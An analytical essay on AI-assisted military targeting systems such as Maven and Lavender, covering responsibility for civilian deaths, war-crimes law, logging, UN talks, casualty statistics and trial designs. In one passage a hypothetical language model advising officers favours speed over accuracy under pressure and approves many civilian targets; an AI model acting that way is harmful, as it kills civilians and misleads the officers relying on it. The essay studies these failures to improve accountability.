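Some of those connections may now exist. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source information about civilian activity around targets and tightened the procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike.

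These changes closely match the failures at Minab. A program that compared the record with a recent image could have detected the fence and the playground, and one that searched public sources could have found the school's website. It is unknown whether the new version would have flagged the school, because that depends on which images, notes and websites it reads. An enemy could also invent a school online to protect a real base. Since the flag only prompts a person to look again, this would usually delay the force but not determine whether it strikes.

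Maven still cannot correct the official databases. If it flags a building and an analyst removes that building from the day's list, the old database entry remains until someone edits it. The building could then return on a later list, or on one drawn up by staff using the database without Maven. The analyst's 2019 warning failed in much the same way, because it changed one system but not the official record.

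Pentagon officials say Maven also does not remove targets by itself, so a commander can presumably still bypass a flag. A stronger design would block the strike until a named officer had examined the flagged discrepancy and recorded a reason for going ahead. This would slow some urgent attacks, but a strike on a building that has stood in the same place for decades can usually be delayed by an hour.

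Developments Today describes a proposal to bar any database entry more than 30 days old from AI recommendations unless a person has reviewed it. The rule would have covered the school. But if several thousand North Korean targets took more than a year to refresh, analysts could not do the same for a list of that size by hand every month. Commanders might then waive the rule as routinely as they reportedly ignored the earlier warnings. The rule would be easier to enforce with a shorter list of targets, or a longer limit for sites that seldom change.

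Neither Central Command nor Palantir has disclosed how many targets the new checks have flagged, or how many of those turned out to be civilian. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that wrong or outdated intelligence could cause deadly errors. Central Command could test the changes by running the new version on the target list as it stood on 27 February, then having analysts with fresh images examine every site it flagged and a random sample of those it didn't. The school should not count towards the result, because the designers already knew about it when they made the changes.

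## Who is responsible when a scored target was a civilian

Critics who say that scoring diffuses responsibility usually make three claims: people who approve a scored target feel less responsible for the death, other people blame them less, and no court can hold anyone to account. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a reviewer may feel lasting guilt over a strike that no court would treat as a crime, and an armed force may punish a sergeant who had no real chance of noticing the mistake.

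### What the reviewer feels

An Israeli officer who used Lavender told Yuval Abraham, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." The officer was comparing the program with soldiers who had just lost friends, so he or she may have meant relief from anger as much as from guilt.

Experiments give the claim less support. In *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (2019), the economists Oliver Kirchkamp and Christina Strobel had people decide how to divide money, sharing the decision with either another person or a computer. The type of partner had no effect on how responsible or guilty people felt. This comparison is useful for a targeting cell, whose members already share decisions with colleagues, but the decisions in the experiment affected only money.

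Orders may affect a reviewer's sense of responsibility more than software does. In *Coercion changes the sense of agency in the human brain* (2016), Emilie Caspar and colleagues studied people who could take money from another participant or give them a painful shock, sometimes by free choice and sometimes on an experimenter's orders. When acting on orders, they perceived a longer delay between pressing the key and its effect, which psychologists read as a weaker sense of having caused the effect. If targeting cells work the same way, superiors who shout for more targets could weaken a reviewer's sense of responsibility wherever the list came from.

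Other evidence suggests that the work leaves some operators severely distressed. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (Devitt, 2022), a chapter on moral responsibility in human-AI military teams, cites a 2019 air force study in which about 6 per cent of drone pilots had post-traumatic stress disorder. Drone crews also report more psychiatric symptoms than pilots who fly in their aircraft, though most suffer no such harm. These crews weren't approving scored targets, but their experience suggests that working through a screen isn't enough to remove guilt.

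Devitt suspects that operators feel less responsible when they defer to automation and more responsible when they distrust it, but says that researchers still need to find out whether this is true. Devitt proposes interview questions, such as at which points in a decision the operator felt responsible, capable, or free to use their own judgement. Before deploying a system, a force could put these questions to two groups of reviewers, one that sees the scores and one that does not.

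Devitt also suggests that software could limit how much disturbing footage each operator sees, as some people propose for social media moderators. This could spare operators some trauma, but an operator who never sees the bodies may also feel less responsible for the deaths.

### Whom other people blame

Devitt expects the public to blame operators too much. Critics of scoring fear nearly the opposite. Armed forces often attribute civilian deaths to a few "bad apples", who kill deliberately, or to "mad apples", who have lost the ability to make sound decisions. Devitt adds "cooked apples", decent soldiers whose own force puts them in situations where they can't make good decisions. These soldiers then take the blame or blame themselves.

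On the account Devitt adopts, people deserve moral blame for a death only if their own faulty conduct caused it or contributed significantly. They must also have understood the situation, been able to intervene and been free to do so. Poor information excuses them unless they avoided finding out more. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target while superiors demand more strikes hardly meets these conditions, while the people who set that pace come much closer to meeting them.

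The argument excuses too much if the conditions are all or nothing. That officer could still have asked for more time, reported that the checks were useless or refused to continue, at some personal risk. Someone who approves dozens of strikes a day for weeks also learns how little the checks involve. It seems more reasonable to hold such an officer partly to blame and the commanders more so.

Devitt also assumes that an armed force can itself be morally responsible, following the political scientist Neta Crawford. Crawford distinguishes genuine accidents from deaths that result from an organisation's routine procedures, which she argues militaries often pass off as accidents. Some philosophers object that an organisation can't feel guilt or shame, but people can still demand that it change its procedures, which would do more to protect civilians than an individual's remorse.

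When an operator takes the blame for a failure largely outside their control, researchers call the operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Devitt's main example is a self-driving Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her and sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had made the safety settings less sensitive because they distracted test drivers. It had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and the operator in this car was looking at a phone.

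Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, which settled with Herzberg's family. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Devitt incorrectly writes that a judge found the operator solely liable, but the example still supports Devitt's point about criminal blame, because only the operator was held criminally responsible.

Devitt cites a count of 12 people whom the US military punished after the hospital strike in Kunduz, through measures such as removal from command, reprimands and retraining. They included a general as well as the aircrew and the special forces team on the ground, so the blame did not fall only on the most junior people. According to Devitt, though, nobody at a higher level took responsibility for the combination of people and technology that had failed.

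Experiments on blame have had mixed results. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Edmond Awad and colleagues, 2020) found that when a human and a computer shared control of a car and both made errors in an imaginary fatal accident, people blamed the computer less than the human. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient after an AI system gave a recommendation. People judged doctors more leniently for giving standard care, and also for following the AI's recommendation.

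Both results can hold if people condemn someone who fails to correct a machine but forgive someone who takes its advice. A target reviewer is in both positions, so neither result is enough to predict how the public would judge a reviewer. The medical result does support the worry that reviewers risk less blame by approving a high score than by rejecting it.

### An honest mistake in law

A war crimes charge depends on what the attacker knew and intended. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses defendants if it means they lacked the state of mind the crime requires. An officer who honestly believed the target was a fighter did not intend to attack a civilian. The article doesn't expressly require the belief to be reasonable, and the court's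 judges have mostly held that recklessness falls short of the intent the statute requires.

The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was stricter. Additional Protocol I prohibits "wilfully" attacking civilians, and the tribunal read that word to include recklessness when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, in 2003 for the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo. In doubtful cases, prosecutors had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant, so an unreasonable belief was no defence. The presumption of civilian status doesn't help prosecutors much, because the tribunal's appeal judges held in 2004 that it governs how soldiers must act and that prosecutors must still prove the victim was a civilian.

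Commanders can also be guilty of crimes that they should have known their troops were committing. But if the officer who approved a strike made an honest mistake, there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent.

The United States, Iraq and Iran don't belong to the ICC, so for most of the American strikes in this dispute the realistic venue is a US court-martial. American military law punishes neglect of duty and killing through culpable negligence. Neither offence requires an intention to attack civilians, so people can be prosecuted for a strike that hit civilians by mistake. But the military has to investigate and charge its own people. After the strike on a hospital in Kunduz, the US military decided that it was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital, and punished those involved administratively.

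### What a score could prove

A high score would usually help the defence. If an officer saw a score of 92 beside a man's name, that is good evidence that the officer honestly believed the man was a fighter. Whether the belief was reasonable depends on what else the officer knew. The score is a poor excuse if the officer had read a test report showing that scores above 90 were right only 70 per cent of the time, if a child was visible in the video, or if an analyst had just called to say that the phone had changed hands.

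If the force never tested its scores, some of the blame shifts from the officer to the force. Criminal law handles this badly because it depends on what individuals knew and intended. Suppose an engineer knows that the program often confuses relatives who share phones, an analyst knows that a suspect's phone now belongs to his brother, and the commander knows neither fact. Together they know enough to stop the strike, but none of them knows that the target is probably a civilian. Blanchard and Bruun call this the "many hands problem" and add that using software early in targeting can make it harder to trace how a decision was made. They also stress that legal responsibility can't pass to a machine.

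A recorded low score is evidence against the officer. A score of 60, for example, shows that the officer knew there was serious doubt, but recklessness usually also requires that taking the risk was unjustified. That is much harder to show if the man seemed about to fire on a convoy than if he was asleep at home. At the ICC, even knowing there was a 40 per cent chance that the man was a civilian would probably not amount to knowing that he was one.

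Responsibility is harder to assign when a commander approves a whole list of targets. In the earlier example, 200 candidates each had a 62 per cent probability of being real targets. A commander who approves all of them can't say which are civilians but can be practically certain that dozens are. A prosecutor might argue that this certainty counts as knowledge, but the same reasoning applies to the 800 candidates at 97 per cent. If the errors are independent, the chance that this group contains no civilians is less than one in a billion. Under this argument, almost any large campaign would be criminal, including one that relied entirely on human analysts, unless a court also decided what share of civilians was too high.

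Prosecutors might do better to investigate whoever chose the score threshold for targeting. That person had time to think, had access to the test results and wasn't looking at a threatening figure on a screen. If commanders lowered the threshold because they had run out of targets, after being warned that the error rate would rise, a record of the change would be stronger evidence of recklessness than any single score.

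Sometimes nobody is at fault the first time a system fails. Kwik imagines a language model that advises officers on targets and has passed its tests. Under pressure, the officers phrase their questions urgently, and the model favours speed over accuracy. After a month, an outside group reports that many of the approved targets were civilians. Kwik regards this as a genuine accident because neither the testers nor the officers had reason to expect it, but argues that the force must then do everything feasible to prevent it from happening again. An officer who has read the report and keeps using the model in the same way can't claim the same excuse. Kwik also proposes a reporting system, as good practice and not as a settled legal duty. Without one, the same accident could happen in other units that had no reason to expect it.

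### When the state is responsible

A state can break international law even if none of its soldiers committed a crime. Under the rules that the UN's International Law Commission finished in 2001, a state is responsible when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. A soldier's conduct on duty is attributable to the state even if the soldier disobeyed orders. The rules contain no general requirement of intent, so an investigator can consider together what the engineer, the analyst and the commander knew.

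In 1998, during the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, Eritrean aircraft dropped cluster bombs near a school in the Ethiopian town of Mekele. A claims commission did not find that Eritrea had deliberately targeted civilians, but in 2004 it held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions, without identifying a guilty pilot or commander.

The law of armed conflict requires states to take feasible precautions, so a state is not automatically responsible when a civilian dies. A reasonable mistake after a careful check may not be a breach, but relying on an untested score, ignoring a warning or skipping a check would be strong evidence of one.

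Finding somewhere to bring the claim is harder. Bereaved families usually depend on their own government to bring it, and international courts need the consent of the accused state. States often pay without admitting liability, as the United States did for Iran Air Flight 655 and for the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The families get some money but no public finding of what went wrong.

### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

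US forces killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a construction student, in Iraq on the night of 2 February 2024. The strikes that night were a response to a drone attack that had killed three Americans in Jordan. His brother Anmar, a nurse, told Airwars that rescuers searched with torches around the parked car the strike had hit, and that he had to identify the remains.

Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, credited Maven's algorithms with helping to identify the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she told Bloomberg that month. In January 2025, the Pentagon sent the victim's family a letter of condolence that didn't explain how he had died. In a review published that summer, the Pentagon accepted one civilian death from the strikes, and Airwars established that it was his. His brother says the family has received no compensation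 from the US military. The Iraqi Red Crescent offered the equivalent of £141 towards repairs to the house.

When Airwars asked whether AI had played a part, the military cited a "comprehensive internal investigation" that had found no indication of it. The military then said it had "no way of knowing" whether Moore had been describing this strike. These statements could both be true if investigators never examined how the software was used, but then the lack of any indication would be very weak evidence that AI played no part.

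The United States has accepted that it killed al-Rawi, but his family can't find out why, and they would need to know that to judge whether anyone was at fault. If the car was the right target and he was a bystander, his death was not a case of mistaken identity, and the legal questions would be whether the attackers took feasible precautions and whether the expected harm was excessive. If the car was the wrong target, investigators would need to know who or what had selected it.

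### Whether logs would make responsibility clearer

Supporters of these systems argue that software should make it easier to establish who was responsible, because a program can record every score, threshold and override, while a conversation between officers may leave no record. Palantir advertises its AI platform for defence partly on this basis, saying that it "generates a secure digital record of operations". Devitt points out that the company's public material doesn't explain how operators can verify the language model's output. If operators have no means of checking an answer, even a complete record of their approval would mostly help others blame them.

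The records therefore have to cover the decisions made above the operator as well.

| Record | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Strike number linked to the target file and to any casualty report | Whether software had a part in this death |
| Score, reasons and software version on the screen at the time | What the reviewer was told |
| Threshold, and who last changed it | Whether policy let a doubtful case through |
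| Test results available at the time | Whether commanders knew that the scores were too high |
| Evidence opened and time spent | Whether the reviewer made a real check |
| Rejections, and who overruled them | Whether reviewers were free to refuse |

The information in the first row would have been enough to answer Airwars' question about al-Rawi. A log with only the second and fifth rows might show that a reviewer approved a target with a score of 71 in 20 seconds, but not that a superior had lowered the threshold that morning and given one person 200 cases to review by noon.

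People outside the unit also need to be able to read the log, and nobody in the unit should be able to alter or delete entries. A force can gather plenty of evidence and release none of it, as the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry into the Minab strike shows.

Investigators also could not judge officers fairly from only the logs of strikes that hit civilians. Suppose a force strikes 1,000 people, each scored as 90 per cent likely to be a combatant, and 100 turn out to be civilians. Each of those 100 files would show an officer accepting a 10 per cent risk of hitting a civilian, but so would the other 900. To tell whether an officer was careless or unlucky, investigators would have to compare the 100 files with a random sample of the rest.

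Officers who know that a low score could be used as evidence may prefer software that reports only a label, or may stop recording their doubts. An armed force could discourage this by treating a missing record as a failure in itself and by protecting reviewers who reject a target in good faith. Under these conditions, logs could plausibly clarify who is responsible, but no armed force has published enough of its logs for outsiders to test this.

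### What the UN talks would cover

An international rule could require such records, but the UN talks on autonomous weapons are unlikely to produce one for systems that only recommend targets. The talks take place in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons. A group of government experts adopted a final report containing elements of a possible agreement by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair in a United Nations transcript. The treaty's members met in November to decide what to do with those elements. Foulkes's *Killer robots* (2026), for NPR, reports that they failed to agree on binding rules. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, reports that opposition from countries including the United States and Russia weakened the agreement they did reach, which leaves open whether any future measures will be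 binding.

The experts' report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". On an ordinary reading, a person who approves each target has intervened, so the description doesn't cover Lavender as the Israeli officers describe it, or Maven when a human makes the final decision.

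The boundary is less firm than that suggests. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates that a system should be judged by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. A platform that could attack by itself would therefore seem to be covered even if its users always approved the targets. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' December 2025 draft, limited the description to a "functionally integrated" combination. The experts have since dropped that phrase, though the chair said the meaning hadn't changed. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari doubts this and argues that the new wording, read literally, might include sensors and software that merely feed into an autonomous weapon. If so, Maven could be covered when it passes a target to a drone that attacks by itself, but not when it passes the same target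 to a pilot.

The description depends only on whether a human intervenes, and a reviewer who glances at a name for 20 seconds counts as intervening. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a decision-support system can in effect become an autonomous weapon when its operator passively approves its recommendations. A government could avoid the rules by keeping one such operator in place.

The July draft of the experts' report came closest to a logging rule. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed the draft's requirement that the operation of autonomous weapons be traceable and explainable. That requirement wouldn't apply to software that doesn't fit the description of an autonomous weapon, and Turkey stated for the record that the elements create no new legal obligations. Even for autonomous weapons, governments disagree about what people must do.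 Varella (2026) reported in the March *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the United States wanted to replace "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care".

Governments could add decision-support systems to the agenda of these talks or start separate ones. Blanchard and Bruun found no forum dedicated to these systems in 2025, and they see drawbacks in both options. The existing talks mostly avoid singling out AI, so they could overlook problems specific to it, while new talks would take years and might produce conflicting rules.

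National legal reviews could work faster. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined it to check whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful before using them. The law is unsettled on whether this includes software that only recommends targets, but the ICRC argues that it does when the software influences how a force uses its weapons. A government that accepted this view could refuse to approve a targeting program until the program kept the records an investigator would need.

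## What casualty records show and what evidence could settle the dispute

Without logs that connect a death to a score, outsiders have had to rely on counts of strikes and casualties. The most direct attempt is *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that The Intercept and Airwars published together in November. It compares US strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when Maven's image-recognition models reached an airbase there.

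### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the investigation, gives the figures for the two years on either side of Maven's arrival. The death counts are minimums, and the last row is calculated by division.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
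|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. In the opening formula, the clearest change was in N, the number of targets.

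It is much less certain that each strike became more dangerous. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31, so the share of harmful strikes rose from about 14 to 20 per cent. The standard error of that 6-point difference, a measure of how much it would typically vary by chance, is:

√(0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 64 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 153) ≈ 0.054

The standard error is about 5 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly 4 points to a rise of 17. Even if the underlying risk had not changed, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in four. The calculation treats strikes as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger if one unit made the same mistake several times in a month. Deaths per strike are even less certain, because one disastrous strike can add a dozen deaths to either side of the comparison.

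With so few strikes, the comparison could reliably detect only a very large change, such as a rise from 14 to 30 per cent. Shabibi rightly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but the figures are also poor evidence that it made individual strikes worse.

### What else changed in 2017

Shabibi doesn't claim that Maven caused the rise, and names several other changes that could have contributed. The most important came in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of "active hostilities", according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. The administration loosened the near-certainty standard for strikes there and let officers lower in the chain of command approve them. The military also relied more on private contractors.

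Several possible causes changed at around the same time, so a simple comparison can't separate their effects, a problem statisticians call confounding. The Somalia figures are consistent with Maven having either reduced or increased harm. If the looser rules alone would have raised the share of harmful strikes from 14 to 26 per cent, the observed 20 per cent would mean that Maven prevented nearly a quarter of the harmful strikes that would otherwise have occurred. If the looser rules made no difference to that share, Maven may have increased it.

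Airwars could probably learn a little more from its existing data by comparing only the last nine months of the "before" period with the two years afterwards. The looser rules already applied in those nine months, so this would hold the rules roughly constant, but it would leave even fewer strikes to compare.

The pace of US strikes in Somalia has varied widely between presidents. Common Dreams cites a count by Dave DeCamp of Antiwar.com, based on US military data, of 48 strikes in Barack Obama's eight years, 63 in 2019 alone, 51 in Joe Biden's four years and 96 in 2025 by mid-November. The Pentagon was still developing and using Maven under Biden, when strikes fell to about 13 a year. The software may make a faster campaign possible, but the president still decides whether to pursue one.

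Nobody outside the military knows how many of the 153 strikes used Maven. If it helped with a quarter of them and halved the share of those that were harmful, the share of harmful strikes among all 153 would fall only from 14 to about 12 per cent. Shabibi reports that the number of strikes Maven aided in Iraq and Syria, where it arrived in the same month, is classified.

Somalia may also be a poor guide to other wars. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told the reporter Katrina Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than higher-profile conflicts. A force may use the same software more carefully in countries where it cares more about mistakes.

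Bot Mutiny reports that a Palantir spokesperson, asked about the findings, called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The quoted reply gives no casualty figures, and it describes a later product, because Palantir took over only after Google withdrew from the project in 2018. The models that reached Somalia marked objects in drone video and, as far as anyone has reported, did not flag doubtful targets for extra review. The Somalia figures therefore can't test the main claim made for such flags.

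### Who counts as a civilian

All of these ratios depend on whom the records count as civilians. After a US air strike hit a vehicle near the Somali town of El Buur on 1 April 2018, US Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later, it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child (The Intercept, 2019). In the first half of 2019, the command internally tracked seven reports of attacks by US and allied forces that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. It acknowledged no civilian casualties for that year, according to The Intercept (2020). The Nation found that the command, the Pentagon and the National Security Council would not clarify whom they counted as a "terrorist".

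A 25-year-old man killed because he was mistaken for a militant is much more likely than a small child to remain recorded as one, and better classification is supposed to prevent deaths like his. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, from 37 incidents with fair sourcing or US confirmation, and 3,192 to 4,877 reported militant deaths. If just 3 per cent of those reported militants were civilians, there would be 96 to 146 more civilian deaths, roughly doubling the toll.

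Casualty counts also depend on the standard of evidence. When Airwars includes weaker allegations, its range for Somalia rises to between 244 and 407 civilian deaths, while the US military accepts five. The 104 deaths in Shabibi's four-year comparison exceed the minimum of 91 for the whole period since 2007, so the comparison presumably includes some weaker allegations. If local media reported more of these after 2017, part of the apparent rise in harm could be due to better reporting.

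The same dispute in Gaza involves tens of thousands of people. In August 2025, the Guardian, *+972* and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call reported on a classified Israeli intelligence database of members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. That May, the database listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, and Gaza's health ministry had by then counted about 53,000 deaths. The 83 per cent estimate of the civilian share is based on these two figures. The Israeli military said the figures were incorrect but did not specify which ones.

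The civilian share would be lower than 83 per cent if the army killed fighters whom it never identified. Israeli officials had claimed as many as 20,000 dead militants, which would reduce the share to 62 per cent. It would rise to 85 per cent if a tenth of the 8,900 people listed as fighters in the database were really civilians. In either case, most of the dead would still be civilians.

The database is much less useful for judging Lavender. It can't show how many civilians the army mistook for fighters and how many died because they were near one. And if Lavender's ratings helped put names into the database, checking Lavender against it would partly mean comparing the program with its own output.

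### What the totals from Yemen and Iran can show

The United States is one of the few countries whose military publishes a count of the civilians it has killed. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes the Pentagon's report to Congress for 2025. In spring 2025, the US military carried out more than 1,000 strikes on Yemen's Houthi movement in seven weeks. The military has acknowledged killing 153 civilians in three incidents: five in Sanaa, 80 at Ras Isa port and 68 at a detention centre. Airwars had counted at least 224 deaths in at least 30 incidents.

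Two attacks account for 97 per cent of the deaths the military accepted, so the annual total is weak evidence of how well the military classified its other targets. Most of the dead at Ras Isa worked at the port. A program that correctly labelled the site as a port would not have saved them, because the dispute is about whether US forces should have attacked it. Airwars notes that Human Rights Watch called the attack an apparent war crime.

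Official figures establish a minimum, but some are much closer to independent counts than others. In the war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the US-led coalition acknowledged 1,417 civilian deaths, while Airwars estimated at least 8,300.

| Campaign | Deaths accepted officially | Airwars' minimum | Official count as a share of Airwars' minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia since 2007 | 5 | 91 | 5% |
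| Iraq and Syria, against Islamic State | 1,417 | 8,300 | 17% |
| Yemen, 2025 | 153 | 224 | 68% |

Anyone who used only official figures could mistake a more candid military for a more dangerous one. The gaps also vary within a single year. For 2021, the Pentagon accepted 12 deaths, all in Afghanistan, although Airwars (2022) had documented 15 in Syria. All three Yemeni incidents in the latest report came to the military from Airwars, so the official count depends partly on the work of the people who later use it as a check. According to the Antiwar.com report *US Launches a Series of Airstrikes in Somalia, Civilians Reported Killed*, in 2025 Africa Command stopped sharing casualty figures and assessments of civilian harm, so researchers can no longer use official data to extend the Somalia comparison.

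The Pentagon's report stops at the end of 2025, so it leaves out the war in Iran. A full count for Iran would show the scale of the harm but not what the software contributed. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary by Brian Hudson, Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes there, which leaves hardly any strikes made without it to compare against.

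Comparing one war with another doesn't isolate the software's effect. Airwars' figures imply that about 3 per cent of US strikes in Yemen in 2025 led to reports of civilian harm, compared with 20 per cent in Somalia after 2017. The targets, weapons and opportunities for witnesses to report deaths all differed, so the lower rate in Yemen shouldn't be credited to the software.

### What breast screening can teach

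Medical researchers have tested a similar arrangement, in which software scores every case to help decide which ones need a closer look. A randomised trial assigns the software by chance, so a rule change halfway through affects the groups with and without it alike.

Sweden's MASAI trial assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI support. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

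The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a screening that missed them and the next one. They resemble civilians whom neither the software nor the reviewer catches. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports final rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93. But the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, so the difference could easily be chance. The trial did meet its goal of showing that AI support was no more than 20 per cent worse.

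In the trial, screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and false alarms were equally common in both groups. AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. Sánchez's review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Similarly, a targeting study that counted only the errors reviewers caught would not show whether fewer civilians died.

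A second Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, comes closer to a flag. Its software examined the mammograms of 59,810 women with normal results and flagged 4,555 (7.6 per cent) as likely to have a hidden cancer, according to Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*. Of those flagged, 1,315 joined a trial that randomly offered some of them an MRI scan. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that over 27 months, 26.1 per 1,000 women without MRI had a cancer that doctors found late, compared with 4.8 per 1,000 with it. The Lancet published these results on 30 November.

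If the two groups were about equal in size, that is roughly 17 women against three. The numbers are small, but so large a gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The software is still a research tool and isn't approved for clinical use, and the researchers say they need to follow patients for longer to learn whether the scans save lives.

This is the best evidence from any field discussed here that a risk score followed by a second look can prevent serious errors. The second look used a different machine, which could show tumours that the X-ray missed. For a targeting cell, the equivalent would be a new drone pass or a call to someone who knows the building.

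It also matters whom the software flags. Hall reports that an earlier trial, DENSE, offered MRI to women with very dense breasts and reduced interval cancers by 4.1 per 1,000. The reduction in ScreenTrustMRI was 19.4 per 1,000. The trials studied different groups of women, so the software may not account for the whole difference.

Flags can also improve without catching more of the errors that people miss. In the study of different software versions, which used Norwegian data, an update raised the share of screen-detected cancers with the top score from 87.1 to 93.5 per cent, but the share of interval cancers with the top score stayed at about 45 per cent. The newer version got better at recognising cancers that radiologists were already finding. A military supplier could report a similar improvement in f, the share of civilians who get a flag, by testing its software only on mistakes that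 analysts had caught.

The comparison with cancer screening has limits. Doctors eventually learn which women had cancer, including most of those with low scores, whereas armies mainly investigate people they have struck. Unlike tumours, fighters can change their behaviour to avoid detection. A woman who gets a false alarm chose to be screened, and the error leads to more tests rather than a strike. A screening programme also invites the same number of women however fast the software works, whereas an army can use the time saved to select more targets.

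Scoring people may also be harder than reading mammograms. Sánchez found that AI helped doctors with narrow detection tasks but not with open-ended diagnosis. Spotting a child in a courtyard resembles reading a mammogram, but deciding whether a man belongs to an armed group is more like a difficult diagnosis. In the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and doctors without it 74 per cent, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the result suggests that accurate software doesn't automatically make its users accurate.

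Researchers who study medical screening keep running larger trials. In November, England launched one that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million, according to Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### How many strikes a study would need

Civilian harm is much more common in air strikes than interval cancer is in screening, so a study of strikes could be far smaller than MASAI. If a is the share of harmful strikes without flags and b the share with them, the number of strikes needed in each group is roughly:

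n ≈ 7.85 × [a × (1 − a) + b × (1 − b)] ÷ (a − b)²

The 7.85 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. For a fall from 14 to 7 per cent of strikes:

7.85 × (0.1204 + 0.0651) ÷ 0.0049 ≈ 297

So the study needs about 300 strikes in each group. Somalia had 217 in both periods combined.

Halving all harm is an optimistic target. Flags mainly prevent misidentification, and in the opening example they reduced it by 42 per cent. If half of the harmful strikes result from misidentification, that reduction would lower the share of strikes that cause harm from 14 to about 11 per cent. Detecting this drop would take about 2,000 strikes in each group.

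The required number grows again if researchers assign flags to whole units, because strikes by the same unit tend to resemble each other. With 50 strikes per unit and a modest correlation of 0.02 between them, the original 300 becomes nearly 600. A small counterterrorism campaign would never reach these numbers. But the campaign in Yemen reached 1,000 strikes in seven weeks, and the one in Iran would have been large enough for almost any design.

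### Four studies that could decide

Four kinds of study could measure the terms of the opening formula. N is the number of candidate targets, p the share of them who are civilians, f the share of those civilians whom the system flags, and c the share of flagged civilians whom reviewers catch.

| Study | What it measures | Result that would favour scores and flags | Result that would favour the critics | Result that would favour the view that policy matters more |
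|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay old cases | c | Analysts who see scores catch more civilians | Analysts who see scores approve more high-scoring civilians | Extra time helps more than any way of showing the score |
| Hide civilian cases in exercises | f and c | Most hidden civilians get a flag, and reviewers reject them | Reviewers approve flagged civilians or stop checking unflagged cases | Reviewers catch far fewer when superiors demand more targets |
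| Introduce flags in random order | N and total civilian harm | Units with flags harm fewer civilians | Harm per strike stays the same or rises | Harm per strike falls, but extra strikes cancel the benefit |
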